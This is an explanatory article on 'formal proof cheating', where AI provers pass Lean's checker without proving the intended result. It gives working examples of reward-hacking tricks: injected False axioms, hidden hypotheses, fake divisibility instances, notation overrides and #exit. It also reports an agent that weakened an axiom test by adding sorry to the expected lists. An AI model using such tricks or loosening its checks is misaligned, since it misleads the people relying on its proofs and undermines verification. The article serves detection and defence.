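# Formal Proof Cheating by AI Systems: Proofs That Pass a Checker Without Proving the Intended Result

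## What does a proof checker certify?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code and checking the proofs automatically. Rocq and Isabelle are long-established examples, but recent AI work on formal proof mostly uses another, Lean. Lean (2026) reports more than 250,000 unique installations and lists AWS, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library*, written by volunteers, describes proofs in this form as "virtually guaranteed to be correct".

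AI systems now write many such proofs, and some pass the checker without proving the intended result. This is formal proof cheating, and it is possible because the check is narrow. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of test sets for Lean provers, that the checker guarantees only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. Lean does not check whether that statement expresses the mathematics its author had in mind.

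### The parts of a theorem

Here is a small piece of Lean:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_of_double (n m : Nat) (h : n = 2 * m) : IsEven n := ⟨m, h⟩
```

The first line defines `IsEven`: a number n is even when n = 2k for some k. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Prop` is its name for propositions, statements that are true or false.

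The second line is a theorem. Its name is followed by two variables, n and m, and a hypothesis, `h`, that n = 2m. The conclusion, `IsEven n`, is between the last colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `:=` and consists of the number m and the hypothesis `h`, which together show that a suitable k exists.

The *formal statement* is everything that determines what the theorem claims: the hypotheses, the conclusion and every definition that either of them uses. Here that includes the line defining `IsEven`, which a reader who looks only at the theorem will not see. The proof is not part of the formal statement, so someone who asks an AI system for a proof does not need to read the proof, provided they know what the formal statement means and that the check worked.

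### From source text to the kernel

Lean's developers describe the route from text to verdict in Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the language's reference manual. A parser first turns the characters of the file into a syntax tree. Lean then expands macros, which are shorthands for more basic syntax; the sign `∃` is one of them. The *elaborator*, the part that does most of the work, translates the result into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and leaves nothing implicit. In the example the elaborator has to work out that k is a natural number, that `*` means multiplication of natural numbers, and that the angle brackets abbreviate `Exists.intro`, the rule for proving that something exists by giving an instance. Leaving out some detail, the proof comes out as

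```lean
fun n m h => Exists.intro m h
```

This goes to the *kernel*, a small program that checks every definition and proof before Lean adds it to the environment, its record of what the file and its imports have established. The elaborator is large and surely has bugs, but they rarely endanger a proof, because the kernel will reject a garbled one. A bug that garbled the statement would be worse, but the kernel would accept the author's proof only if it happened to fit the wrong statement. Lecture notes from Brown CS 1715 call the kernel "our last resort against soundness bugs", meaning faults that let a checker accept a proof of something false.

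The kernel's check is a type check. Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 7 has the type `Nat`. A proposition is also a type, and the terms of that type are its proofs. *Types and terms*, a set of course notes from Imperial College London, gives the example that the proposition 2 + 2 = 4 has exactly one term, while 2 + 2 = 5 has none, so it has no proof. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

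Implication works the same way. Lean's textbook chapter *Propositions and Proofs* explains that a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The theorem above is a function that takes n, m and a proof that n = 2m, and returns a proof that n is even. The kernel finds that `Exists.intro m h` proves "there is a k with n = 2k", unfolds the definition of `IsEven n`, gets the same proposition, and accepts the proof. If the proof had used `⟨m + 1, h⟩` instead, it would have needed `h` to prove n = 2(m + 1). Lean would have reported an error because `h` proves n = 2m.

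Under a further rule, called proof irrelevance, the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and later theorems can use only the fact that a proof exists. Once accepted, a one-line trick therefore supports later theorems just as well as a deep argument does. A reader cannot tell from the acceptance alone which of the two the file contains.

### Axioms, `sorry` and `#print axioms`

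An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's developers set almost no conditions on new ones, as they explain in Lean's *Axioms*. Any author may declare an axiom of any type, and Lean has no means of testing whether it is true or consistent with the rest. Their example of the danger takes two lines:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
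```

`False` is the proposition that has no proof, and every proposition follows from it. Lean's kernel is correct to accept this file, because 2 = 5 follows from the axiom.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms, the *standard axioms*:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, so that an author can replace one with the other anywhere.
- `Classical.choice` takes the bare fact that a type has an element and produces an element of it. The law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, follows from it with the help of the other axioms.
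- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, the types that mathematicians form by treating related objects as the same object. If a and b are related, it makes their counterparts in the quotient equal. One common construction of the real numbers is a quotient.

The manual uses "standard axioms" more loosely, for seven axioms. Three of the other four mark proofs that depend on Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. The last is `sorryAx`, which Lean uses to implement the placeholder `sorry`. It can take on any type, so it can prove any statement. An author who has not yet found a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will still make the theorem available for use.

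Lean prints a warning at a theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`, but a later theorem that relies on it looks complete. Lean's developers note in their chapter on validating proofs that the editor's blue double check marks, the usual sign of success, appear even when a proof depends on something unfinished.

The command `#print axioms` closes that gap. It follows a theorem through everything that its proof uses and lists every axiom found on the way. For a typical theorem the output looks like this:

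```lean
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Lean reports no axioms for `even_of_double`. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete. Any other unfamiliar name needs explaining, and even familiar names need care when a person reads the list. In Baliuka's (2023) discussion thread *Cheating detection in Lean?*, Jason Yuen posted a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 whose only listed axiom appeared to be `propext`. It was actually an axiom he had declared himself, spelled with a Greek omicron in place of the letter o. Yuen remarked that a computer comparing the two names will not confuse them.

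### Libraries and metaprograms

Most Lean files that contain mathematics begin with `import Mathlib`, which loads the community's shared library of definitions and theorems, so an author can state a theorem about prime numbers or continuous functions without first defining either. The imported definitions become part of the formal statement. For example, Mathlib has a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, and the meaning of a theorem with that conclusion depends on this definition and all the definitions it builds on. In Baliuka's discussion, Johan Commelin gave as a reason to trust such definitions that mathematicians use them to prove other things, and a wrong one would soon cause trouble. This is a good argument for the parts of the library that many people use, but it gives little support to a new definition written for a single theorem.

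A Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, programs that run while Lean is processing the file. Lean is written largely in Lean, so its users can extend nearly all of it. The most familiar metaprograms are tactics, which Lean's *Interlude* describes as small programs that construct the evidence for a proposition. An author names a tactic, the tactic builds a proof term, and the kernel checks that term like any other. An accidental bug in a tactic therefore wastes some of the author's time but does no other harm.

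Besides building proofs, metaprograms can introduce new notation, so that a line that looks like one statement elaborates to another. They can also use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without checking it, and can read and write files on the computer that runs them. For proofs from untrusted authors, Lean's developers therefore provide a tool, the comparator, that builds the submission in isolation and checks it against the requester's own copy of the statement.

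### Training a model against the checker

Developers usually train a language model to write proofs by reinforcement learning. The model receives a formal statement and writes one or more candidate proofs, sometimes several hundred, and Lean checks each one. An accepted proof gets a reward, typically 1, and a rejected one gets 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the accepted proofs more probable, and the cycle repeats with other statements. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained this way. The host of The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* compares Lean's role in that work to the scaffolding of a game.

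Developers like using Lean to grade proofs because nobody has to read them. Human graders are slow and expensive, while Lean can grade attempts around the clock and never accepts an argument because it is well written. This line of work produced specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and general-purpose models now write Lean as well. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, said in a talk that a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the code correct (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*).

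The weakness is that the reward depends only on the checker's verdict. A genuine proof and a trick that both pass each receive a reward of 1, so training makes both more likely. On a hard problem, the model may never find a genuine proof, and then only the trick is rewarded. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence at that point is too limited to support the word "any", since it consists of one bug in a Lean tactic and at least three proofs by a single prover. But the incentive they describe follows directly from how the reward works.

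*Cheating* here means that a proof passes the checker while the intended result remains unproved. People often use the word to imply an intent to deceive as well. The mathematician Terence Tao's remark in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it, could be taken either way. The person who receives a worthless proof is equally badly off whether or not the model meant to deceive, and the proof file alone seldom shows which is the case. Determining intent usually requires other evidence, such as the model's reasoning while it worked.

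Lean's developers also leave motive aside. They divide submissions into honest and malicious ones, and class all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This classification determines how much checking a proof needs and isn't based on any finding about whether models intend to cheat. Defining cheating by its effect awkwardly includes cases where a model faithfully proves the statement it was given, but the person who wrote the statement made a mistake. The model has done nothing wrong, but the requester still has a proof that passes the checker without proving the intended result.

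### Where a pass and the intended result come apart

In September 2025 an AI system called Gauss produced a large Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) asks how anyone should verify such a proof. The common answer, Rute wrote, is to confirm that it compiles, that it uses only the three standard axioms, and that it passes lean4checker, a tool that runs stored proofs through the kernel again. Rute thought this left out two subtler questions, whether the statement is correct and whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean. Lean can therefore accept a proof that does not establish the intended result, even one that claims 7 is even, for any of three reasons: the proof assumes something it shouldn't, the statement doesn't mean what was intended, or the checking software has a bug.

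**What is assumed.** An author can simply declare the claim as an axiom and cite it:

```lean
axiom seven : IsEven 7
theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 := seven
```

Here `#print axioms` lists `seven`, which reveals the assumption. The author could instead make the same assumption a hypothesis by writing `theorem seven_even (h : IsEven 7) : IsEven 7 := h`. The command then lists nothing, because hypotheses are part of the statement and are not axioms, so a reader must read the statement to find the assumption.

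**What the statement means.** The author can leave the theorem's wording alone and alter the definition beneath it:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k
theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 := ⟨7, rfl⟩
```

Under this definition, a number is "even" if it equals some number, so every number is even. (`rfl` is the proof that a thing equals itself.) The proof is valid and uses no axioms. The name `IsEven` misleads human readers but doesn't affect the checker. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated proposition, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, but the name doesn't make it the actual Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement can also differ from the intended one by accident, when somebody translates a problem into Lean and leaves out a condition.

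**Whether the checking software works.** Even when the assumptions and definitions are sound, Lean may accept a proof term it should reject, or report success without a proper check. Such faults are rare, but in July 2026 the project released Lean 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, and so of any theorem.

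Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead group faults by the repair each one needs, so they put stray axioms and software bugs together because a stricter testing setup deals with both. Separating them is more useful to someone who has a finished proof. Axioms appear in a printed list that a program can compare with the three permitted names, but a fault in the checker can make both that list and the checker's acceptance of the proof worthless.

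## How can an added assumption make a theorem pass?

An axiom that states `False`, like the one behind the earlier proof of 2 = 5, proves every statement that Lean can express:

```lean
axiom oops : False
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := oops.elim
```

The theorem claims that every proposition P is true. The rule behind `oops.elim` is perfectly sound. One way to prove P from an assumption is to go through each way in which someone could have proved the assumption, and derive P in each case. `False` has no proofs, so there are no cases to go through. After these two lines, `anything (IsEven 7)` is a proof that 7 is even. `#print axioms anything` then gives

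```lean
'anything' depends on axioms: [oops]
```

The list shows the axiom's name but not its statement. If an author had named it `parity_lemma`, a reader would need to run `#check parity_lemma` to see that the statement is `False`.

A contradictory axiom can also seem plausible. The Lean manual gives an example about functions that take a list and return a list, and that work for elements of any type. Such a function apparently can't depend on what the elements are, so it can only reorder, drop or repeat them. The axiom therefore states that replacing the elements before applying the function gives the same result as replacing them afterwards. This holds in some programming languages, but not in Lean, where the law of excluded middle lets an author define a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Suppose a list has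 one element that isn't a natural number, and that element is replaced with 42. If the replacement comes first, the function is applied to a list of natural numbers and returns the empty list. If the function comes first, it leaves the list unchanged, and the result after the replacement is `[42]`. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, and `False` follows.

The added assumption may also be true. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that takes Wiles's modularity theorem as an axiom assumes nothing false, but it leaves out most of the work.

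### Assumptions that appear in the axiom list

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it *axiom injection* when a prover can "prove" a claim by citing an axiom that states it. The prover may have written the axiom itself, or the axiom could already be in the problem file or a module the file imports. They recommend forbidding axioms in both the file and its imports.

AI provers also declare their own axioms. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan about its 560-billion-parameter prover, describes nine patterns of tricks that a reward-hacking prover used to pass Lean's check without solving the problems. One is to introduce an unproved assumption. In the paper's example, which uses a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, an axiom called `cheat_axiom` above the theorem states `False`, and the proof consists of citing it. The theorem keeps its original wording,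 so a reader who compares only the wording with the problem will find nothing wrong.

An *opaque constant* has a value that Lean never unfolds, and a declaration such as `opaque c : False` looks much like an axiom. Unlike an axiom, an opaque constant is accepted only if the author supplies a value or Lean can find evidence that the type has an element, so this declaration produces an error. Writing `opaque c : False := sorry` avoids the error by hiding the assumption in the value, but `#print axioms` checks the value and lists `sorryAx`.

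If one of forty helper lemmas in a long proof uses `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean warns only at that lemma. Even that warning may be missing, because the command `#guard_msgs`, which authors use to test Lean's messages, has a setting that discards warnings. The axiom list is more dependable. According to the Lean manual, `sorryAx` also appears there when a proof is incomplete for another reason, such as a failed tactic.

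Searching the source for suspicious words is a poor substitute for this list. After using AI to formalise a linear algebra result from one of his own papers, Buhai (2025) asked in *Vibe coding safety* what to check. In one reply, Austin Hatfield listed thirteen terms that he bans to prevent reward hacking. They include `sorry`, `admit` (another way of skipping a proof) and `unsafe`, but not `axiom`, so a search for them would miss the two-line proof of everything.

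`#print axioms` avoids that problem because it examines the stored proof term instead of the source text. However, *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the command inspects the term's syntax, not its logical content. It will list an axiom even if a better proof could have avoided it, and it will miss any assumption that isn't an axiom.

### Assumptions that become part of the statement

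Lean authors use the command `variable` to state once what several theorems have in common, for example that n is a natural number. The same command can bring in a premise that the problem never had, another of LongCat's nine patterns. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable. Here is one way to do it, using the definition of `IsEven` from before:

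```lean
variable (k : Nat) (h1 : k < 5) (h2 : 5 < k)
include h1 h2

theorem seven_even : IsEven 7 :=
  absurd (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2) (Nat.lt_irrefl k)
```

No number is both less than 5 and greater than 5. The proof combines the two premises into k < k, which is impossible, and concludes that 7 is even. `#print axioms` finds nothing:

```lean
'seven_even' does not depend on any axioms
```

This report is correct. Lean has added the variables to the theorem as hypotheses, and anyone who wants to use the theorem must first supply a number k that satisfies both. No such number exists, so the theorem is *vacuous*: it is true but says nothing. `#check seven_even` shows what happened:

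```lean
seven_even (k : Nat) (h1 : k < 5) (h2 : 5 < k) : IsEven 7
```

The `include` line makes the added assumption slightly easier to notice. Before version 4.12, Lean added a variable to a theorem whenever the proof mentioned it, so a change to the proof could silently change the statement.

An author can also write the extra hypothesis directly in the theorem, like the earlier `(h : IsEven 7)`. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) advises readers of Lean to look at the arguments in parentheses before the final colon, because these introduce both the objects and the hypotheses. This check is harder for a research theorem, which may have twenty arguments, most of them necessary, so one that assumes the hard step won't stand out. A contradictory hypothesis may also come from the people who wrote the problem, who can add one by mistake.

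An assumption is harder to find inside a *structure*, which bundles data and facts under one name. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The following Lean file appears to prove it:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

structure EvenNumber where
  val   : Nat
  large : 2 < val
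  even  : IsEven val
  split : ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ val = p + q

theorem goldbach (n : EvenNumber) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ n.val = p + q := n.split
```

An `EvenNumber` has four fields. Its value is a natural number, `large` is a proof that the value is greater than 2, and `even` is a proof that it is even. The last field, `split`, is a proof that the value is the sum of two primes, which is what the theorem claims. To apply the theorem to 100, a user has to build an `EvenNumber` whose value is 100. This requires supplying two primes that sum to 100, such as 3 and 97, and the theorem then returns the fact that the user put in.

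The checks that worked earlier fail here:

```lean
'goldbach' does not depend on any axioms
```

`#check goldbach` doesn't show the assumption either. It prints the theorem as written in the file, with `n : EvenNumber` as the only argument, which reads just like the conjecture. The assumption is now in the definition of `EvenNumber`, where the reader has to look for it.

A structure can legitimately contain a proof. Mathlib's definition of a group contains a proof that the operation is associative, because associativity is part of what mathematicians mean by a group. One useful test is to try to build the structure from the objects that the theorem is supposed to cover. This is easy for a group, given any associative operation with an identity and inverses, but building an `EvenNumber` from an arbitrary even number greater than 2 would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

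*Type classes* allow the same trick. A type class is a kind of structure that Lean can find and fill in automatically. *SITA* (2025), a paper on applying general theorems to particular cases, describes it as a named collection of definitions and assumptions. In a theorem, it usually appears as a name in square brackets, such as `[GoodArithmetic]`. Readers are used to seeing several of these and may assume an extra one is part of the setting.

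Buhai's precautions would have caught the Goldbach file, because he read the two custom definitions in his theorem as well as printing its axioms. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) likewise treats a successful build, an axiom report and a human comparison of the formal and informal statements as answers to different questions, because a valid Lean term can hide circular reasoning.

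### `native_decide`

Some tactics add an axiom even though the word `axiom` appears nowhere in the file. The best known is `native_decide`, which proves statements that a computer can check by calculation, such as that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The ordinary tactic `decide` does such calculations inside Lean's logic, and the kernel checks the result by evaluating it. This is reliable but can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it. If the answer is "true", the tactic adds that answer as an axiom.

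Until early 2026 all such proofs used one general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which let the kernel call on compiled code and take over its answer. Since Lean 4.29.0 each calculation has had an axiom of its own. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change with the axiom list of a test theorem before and after it. The theorem uses `bv_decide`, a related tactic for binary arithmetic:

```lean
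-- before
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
-- after
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new form lets a reader look up exactly which result the compiled program contributed. However, a script that detects `native_decide` by looking for `ofReduceBool` will miss the new axioms. Shreyas Srinivas had suggested in Buhai's discussion in November 2025 that this check should be enough. A script that permits only the three standard axioms rejects both forms. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that uses this as its only rule about axioms, and the rule excludes `sorry`, `admit`, `native_decide` and `bv_decide`.

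With `native_decide`, a reader has to trust Lean's compiler and any replacement code it uses, as well as the kernel. Library authors can use the `implemented_by` annotation to give a function a faster replacement, which compiled code then runs instead. Lean doesn't require a proof that the two versions agree. If they differ on even one input, `native_decide` can prove something false, and people have found real cases of this. An external checker can't repeat the calculation because it has no access to Lean's compiler. The Lean manual expresses less concern about `bv_decide`, which runs fixed compiled code that the developers have vetted.

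Using `native_decide` is usually a shortcut rather than an attempt to cheat. *ProofGate*, an audit of proofs by AI systems, found that all 438 proofs by DeepSeek's prover passed a strict axiom check, as did 186 of 197 by Kimina's. The other eleven all used `native_decide`. They may well be correct, but accepting them means trusting the compiler. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Boris Alexeev said he had also posted such proofs, without knowing it. Another participant, Niels Voss, recalled that the AI company Harmonic had used the tactic in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked those uses by hand and judged them fine.

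### When an assumption is legitimate

An added assumption is legitimate if the author discloses it and either proves it or keeps it as part of the claim. Many published theorems begin with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and Lean can express this with a hypothesis `(h : RiemannHypothesis)`. The result is a valid theorem about what would follow from the hypothesis, and it becomes misleading only if someone states the conclusion without the condition.

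Opinions differ on whether an axiom can serve the same purpose. The Lean manual suggests using axioms to explore an idea before taking the time to prove it. The Lean community's guidelines treat any user-defined axiom as a sign that the proof is incomplete. Rute can imagine accepting an axiom that isolates an important earlier result too hard to formalise, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". For a finished result, a hypothesis is the better choice because anyone who uses the theorem later must either prove the hypothesis or repeat it. An axiom carries over to later theorems without appearing in their statements, so readers may not notice it until they print the list of axioms a theorem depends on.

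Unfinished projects need placeholders such as `sorry`. LongCat's prover often starts with a sketch, which proves the main theorem from helper lemmas that still end in `sorry`. For a 1969 Putnam problem, the prover has to show that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 divides the sum of the divisors of n. The sketch has four helper lemmas, two about the remainders of n and two showing that the sum is divisible by 3 and by 8. The main proof combines them, and the prover can work on each lemma separately. Some checking tools allow for this stage. For example, Axiom Math's *verify proof* has a `permitted_sorries` option that lets a user name the theorems that may still lack a proof.

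LongCat also turns finished lemmas back into axioms during a long search. Their full proofs would take up a lot of the prover's context, so the system gives it only the statements, written as axioms. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that this makes proofs of thousands of lines feasible. The instructions allow the model to cite these axioms but not to add any. This is sound as long as the system keeps the real proofs and puts them back before the final check. Any axiom it failed to replace would appear in the axiom list.

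Disclosing an added assumption helps only if nobody tampers with the record of it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalised part of a famous result in quantum computing. The team turned one unproved classical premise into an explicit hypothesis and added an automatic test that compared the theorem's axioms with a list of expected ones. The test didn't detect hypotheses, so the team relied on source scans and mathematical review to check those. Later, during an automated repair session, the test failed because a helper lemma had no proof. An agent made it pass by adding `sorry` to the expected axioms of two theorems. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later, and a further edit restored the lists and proved the lemma before anything reached the main version of the project. This was the project's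 only recorded case of an agent loosening those lists.

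## How can a changed definition or statement pass as the original?

A proof's author can also change what the theorem claims without changing the axioms. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes nine tricks, two of which are the added axioms and variables discussed above. The other seven leave the axiom list clean and instead replace the theorem, change something it depends on, or stop Lean before it reaches the theorem.

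Meituan's team identified the tricks by parsing benchmark problems and the prover's solutions into syntax trees and comparing them. The grading program had checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the prover could edit everything else in the file. Legitimate proofs need much of this freedom, because long ones use helper lemmas and sometimes new definitions. The paper demonstrates all nine tricks on one competition problem. The code seems to be illustrative rather than the prover's output, and two of the demonstrations don't match their descriptions.

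### Putnam 2025 B3, solved honestly

The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In Problem B3 of the 2025 paper, S is a nonempty set of positive integers such that whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S. Contestants had to determine whether S must contain all the positive integers.

The answer is yes. S has at least one element, and 1 divides every number, so 1 is in S. Taking n = 1 gives 2025 − 15 = 2010, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, so 2, 3 and 5 are in S. The number 7 does not divide 2010, but 3 is in S, so every divisor of 2025³ − 15³ is also in S. This difference is 8,303,762,250, or 7 × 1,186,251,750, so 7 is in S.

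The solution in Harvey Mudd College Magazine's *Sharpen Your Pencils* (2026) generalises this by induction, using the factorisation 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ = 15ⁿ(135ⁿ − 1). Suppose every positive integer below N is in S, and write N = 3ᵃ5ᵇc, where neither 3 nor 5 divides c. Euler's theorem gives an exponent k, smaller than c unless c = 1, such that c divides 135ᵏ − 1. Let m be k times the larger of a and b, or just k if both are zero. Then m is less than N, so m is in S. Since 3ᵃ5ᵇ divides 15ᵐ and c divides 135ᵐ − 1, N divides 2025ᵐ − 15ᵐ, so N is in S. For N = 7, Euler's theorem gives k = 6, although the smaller exponent 3 from the previous paragraph also works.

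The formal statement, as the paper gives it, is

```lean
theorem putnam_2025_b3 :
    ((True) : Prop) ↔
    ∀ S : Set ℕ,
      S.Nonempty →
      (∀ n ∈ S, 0 < n) →
      (∀ n ∈ S, ∀ d : ℕ, 0 < d → d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n) → d ∈ S) →
      S = {n : ℕ | 0 < n} := by sorry
```

The `True` in the second line is the answer, "yes". The rest is the claim that any set S with the three listed properties equals the set of all positive integers. The sign `∣` means "divides".

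### The same theorem with a fake divisibility

Now add one line above the theorem:

```lean
local instance fake : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This works because `∣` has no fixed meaning in Lean. Divisibility applies to integers and polynomials as well as natural numbers, so the type class `Dvd` provides the operation, and an *instance* of the class defines it for one type. When the elaborator finds `∣` between two natural numbers, it searches for an instance of `Dvd ℕ`, normally trying the most recent one first. In the library's instance, d divides x if x = d × c for some c. The new instance returns `True` for any two numbers, so every number divides every other. The word `local` keeps the instance from affecting other files.

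The proof is now short. This is a condensed version of the one in the paper:

```lean
  constructor
  · intro _ S hnonempty hpos hdiv
    obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hnonempty
    ext d
    exact ⟨hpos d, fun hd => hdiv n hn d hd trivial⟩
  · intro _; trivial
```

The third line takes some element n of S. To show that an arbitrary positive number d is in S, the proof applies the problem's main hypothesis, `hdiv`, which requires a proof that d divides 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. Under the fake instance, that divisibility claim is the proposition `True`, which `trivial` proves. If n = 1 and d = 7, for example, this step puts 7 in S even though 7 does not divide 2010. The same step puts every positive integer in S without factorisation, induction or Euler's theorem.

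Every character of the theorem is the same as before, but its meaning has changed. It now says that if a nonempty set of positive integers contains all of them as soon as it contains one, then it contains all of them. This is true, and Lean is right to accept the proof. `#print axioms` lists nothing beyond the standard axioms. `#check` doesn't help either, because Lean normally hides instances when it prints a statement. The setting `pp.explicit` makes it print them. With the arithmetic abbreviated, the relevant parts of the honest and the fake statement are

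```lean
@Dvd.dvd ℕ Nat.instDvdNat d (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)
@Dvd.dvd ℕ fake d (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)
```

The paper's description of this pattern doesn't match the code. It describes supplying a fake instance for a type that has no elements, such as `False`. Building one would require a proof of `False`, and therefore an axiom or `sorry` that `#print axioms` would list. The code requires neither, because `fun _ _ => True` is a legal definition of a relation between natural numbers, though that relation is not divisibility.

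Banning local instances would stop this trick but would also block legitimate work, because library authors routinely use local instances, for example to turn on classical reasoning within one file.

### Redefined names and altered prerequisites

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) sorts Lean declarations into three main kinds: theorems, definitions, and type classes with their instances. A grader that protects only the target theorem still allows changes to definitions, type classes, and instances.

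Ordinary definitions are harder to replace than instances. In Baliuka's discussion, Johan Commelin noted that Lean reports an error if an untrusted file tries to define a name that Mathlib already uses. But the full name of a definition includes its *namespace*, a prefix that authors use to group related declarations, and inside a namespace Lean prefers the names that belong to it. Mathlib has a definition called `Even`, and this file gets around it:

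```lean
import Mathlib

namespace Contest
def Even (_ : ℕ) : Prop := True
theorem seven_even : Even 7 := trivial
end Contest
```

The new definition doesn't clash with Mathlib's `Even` because its full name is `Contest.Even`. The theorem appears to be about Mathlib's even numbers but uses the definition on the line above it. After the namespace ends, `#check Contest.seven_even` prints `Contest.Even 7`, which shows which definition the theorem uses.

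An author can change what a name refers to without defining anything, either deliberately or by mistake. The command `open` lets a file use short names from a namespace, and the prover in Meituan's training could add `open` commands freely. With `open Real`, `sqrt 2` means the real number 1.414…, so the claim `sqrt 2 = 1` is false. With `open Nat`, `sqrt` means the square root for natural numbers, which rounds down, so the same claim is true.

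The paper's demonstration of a redefined concept is less convincing. It defines a function called `pow` that always returns 0 and then states the theorem with `pow 2025 n - pow 15 n`. The difference is always 0, and every number divides 0, so the rest of the proof is easy. But the original statement uses `^`, not `pow`, and the demonstration also renames the theorem `putnam_2025_b3_hijacked`. Anyone who compared the two texts would notice both changes. To change the meaning of `^` without editing the statement, an author would have to supply a new instance or new notation for it.

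A problem file may also define some of its own terms before the theorem, and a prover can edit those definitions. The paper's example imagines that the file for B3 contained the line `def year : ℕ := 2025` and that the theorem said `year ^ n - 15 ^ n`. The cheat changes the definition to

```lean
def year : ℕ := 15
```

and the difference is again 0. Here the theorem's text really doesn't change. The person who set the problem can catch this easily by comparing the definition with the original, but someone who sees only the submission has to know that `year` was meant to be 2025. A change from 2025 to 15 stands out more than most. In a research formalisation with dozens of definitions, the altered one might differ by a single `<` that should be `≤`.

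### Changed notation

A fake instance changes the meaning of a sign during elaboration. An author can intervene earlier and change how Lean reads the sign. According to Lean's manual, a single kind of syntax can have several macros. The paper's catalogue has an entry for this too, covering `macro`, `elab`, `syntax` and `notation`. For B3, two lines are enough:

```lean
def related (_ _ : ℕ) : Prop := True
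local infix:50 (priority := high) " ∣ " => related
```

The second line makes Lean read `d ∣ x` as `related d x`, and its high priority overrides the library's reading. The short proof from before works again. This time the elaborated statement doesn't contain `Dvd`, so a checker that looked only for suspicious instances of `Dvd` would find none.

The `infix` command also sets how Lean prints the new relation. Within this file, `#check` will print `related d x` as `d ∣ x`, so the printed statement looks like the original. The paper's broader category includes metaprograms that interfere with elaboration or hide errors, which can do more damage than a misleading symbol.

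### Replacing the theorem or skipping it

Some tricks are much cruder. The first in the paper's catalogue keeps the theorem's name and throws away its content:

```lean
theorem putnam_2025_b3 : ((True) : Prop) ↔ True := by rfl
```

A changed statement earns a reward only if the grader checks the theorem's name but not its statement. A similar problem occurs when people use language models for informal mathematics. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, warns that models sometimes rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Rewriting a problem is a normal way to solve it, as long as the proof also derives the original statement from the new one. In Lean, that derivation would be a second theorem.

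Another trick uses `#exit`, a command that tells Lean to ignore the rest of the file:

```lean
import Mathlib
#exit
theorem putnam_2025_b3 : ((True) : Prop) ↔ ...
```

Lean ignores everything below `#exit`, so that text could be nonsense. Lean gives a warning but no error, so a grader that checks only for errors counts the build as successful. A grader that also searches the text for the original theorem will find it word for word. Lean also ignores a `#print axioms` command added at the end of the file. The theorem is never defined, so any attempt to use `putnam_2025_b3` from another file will fail with an unknown name.

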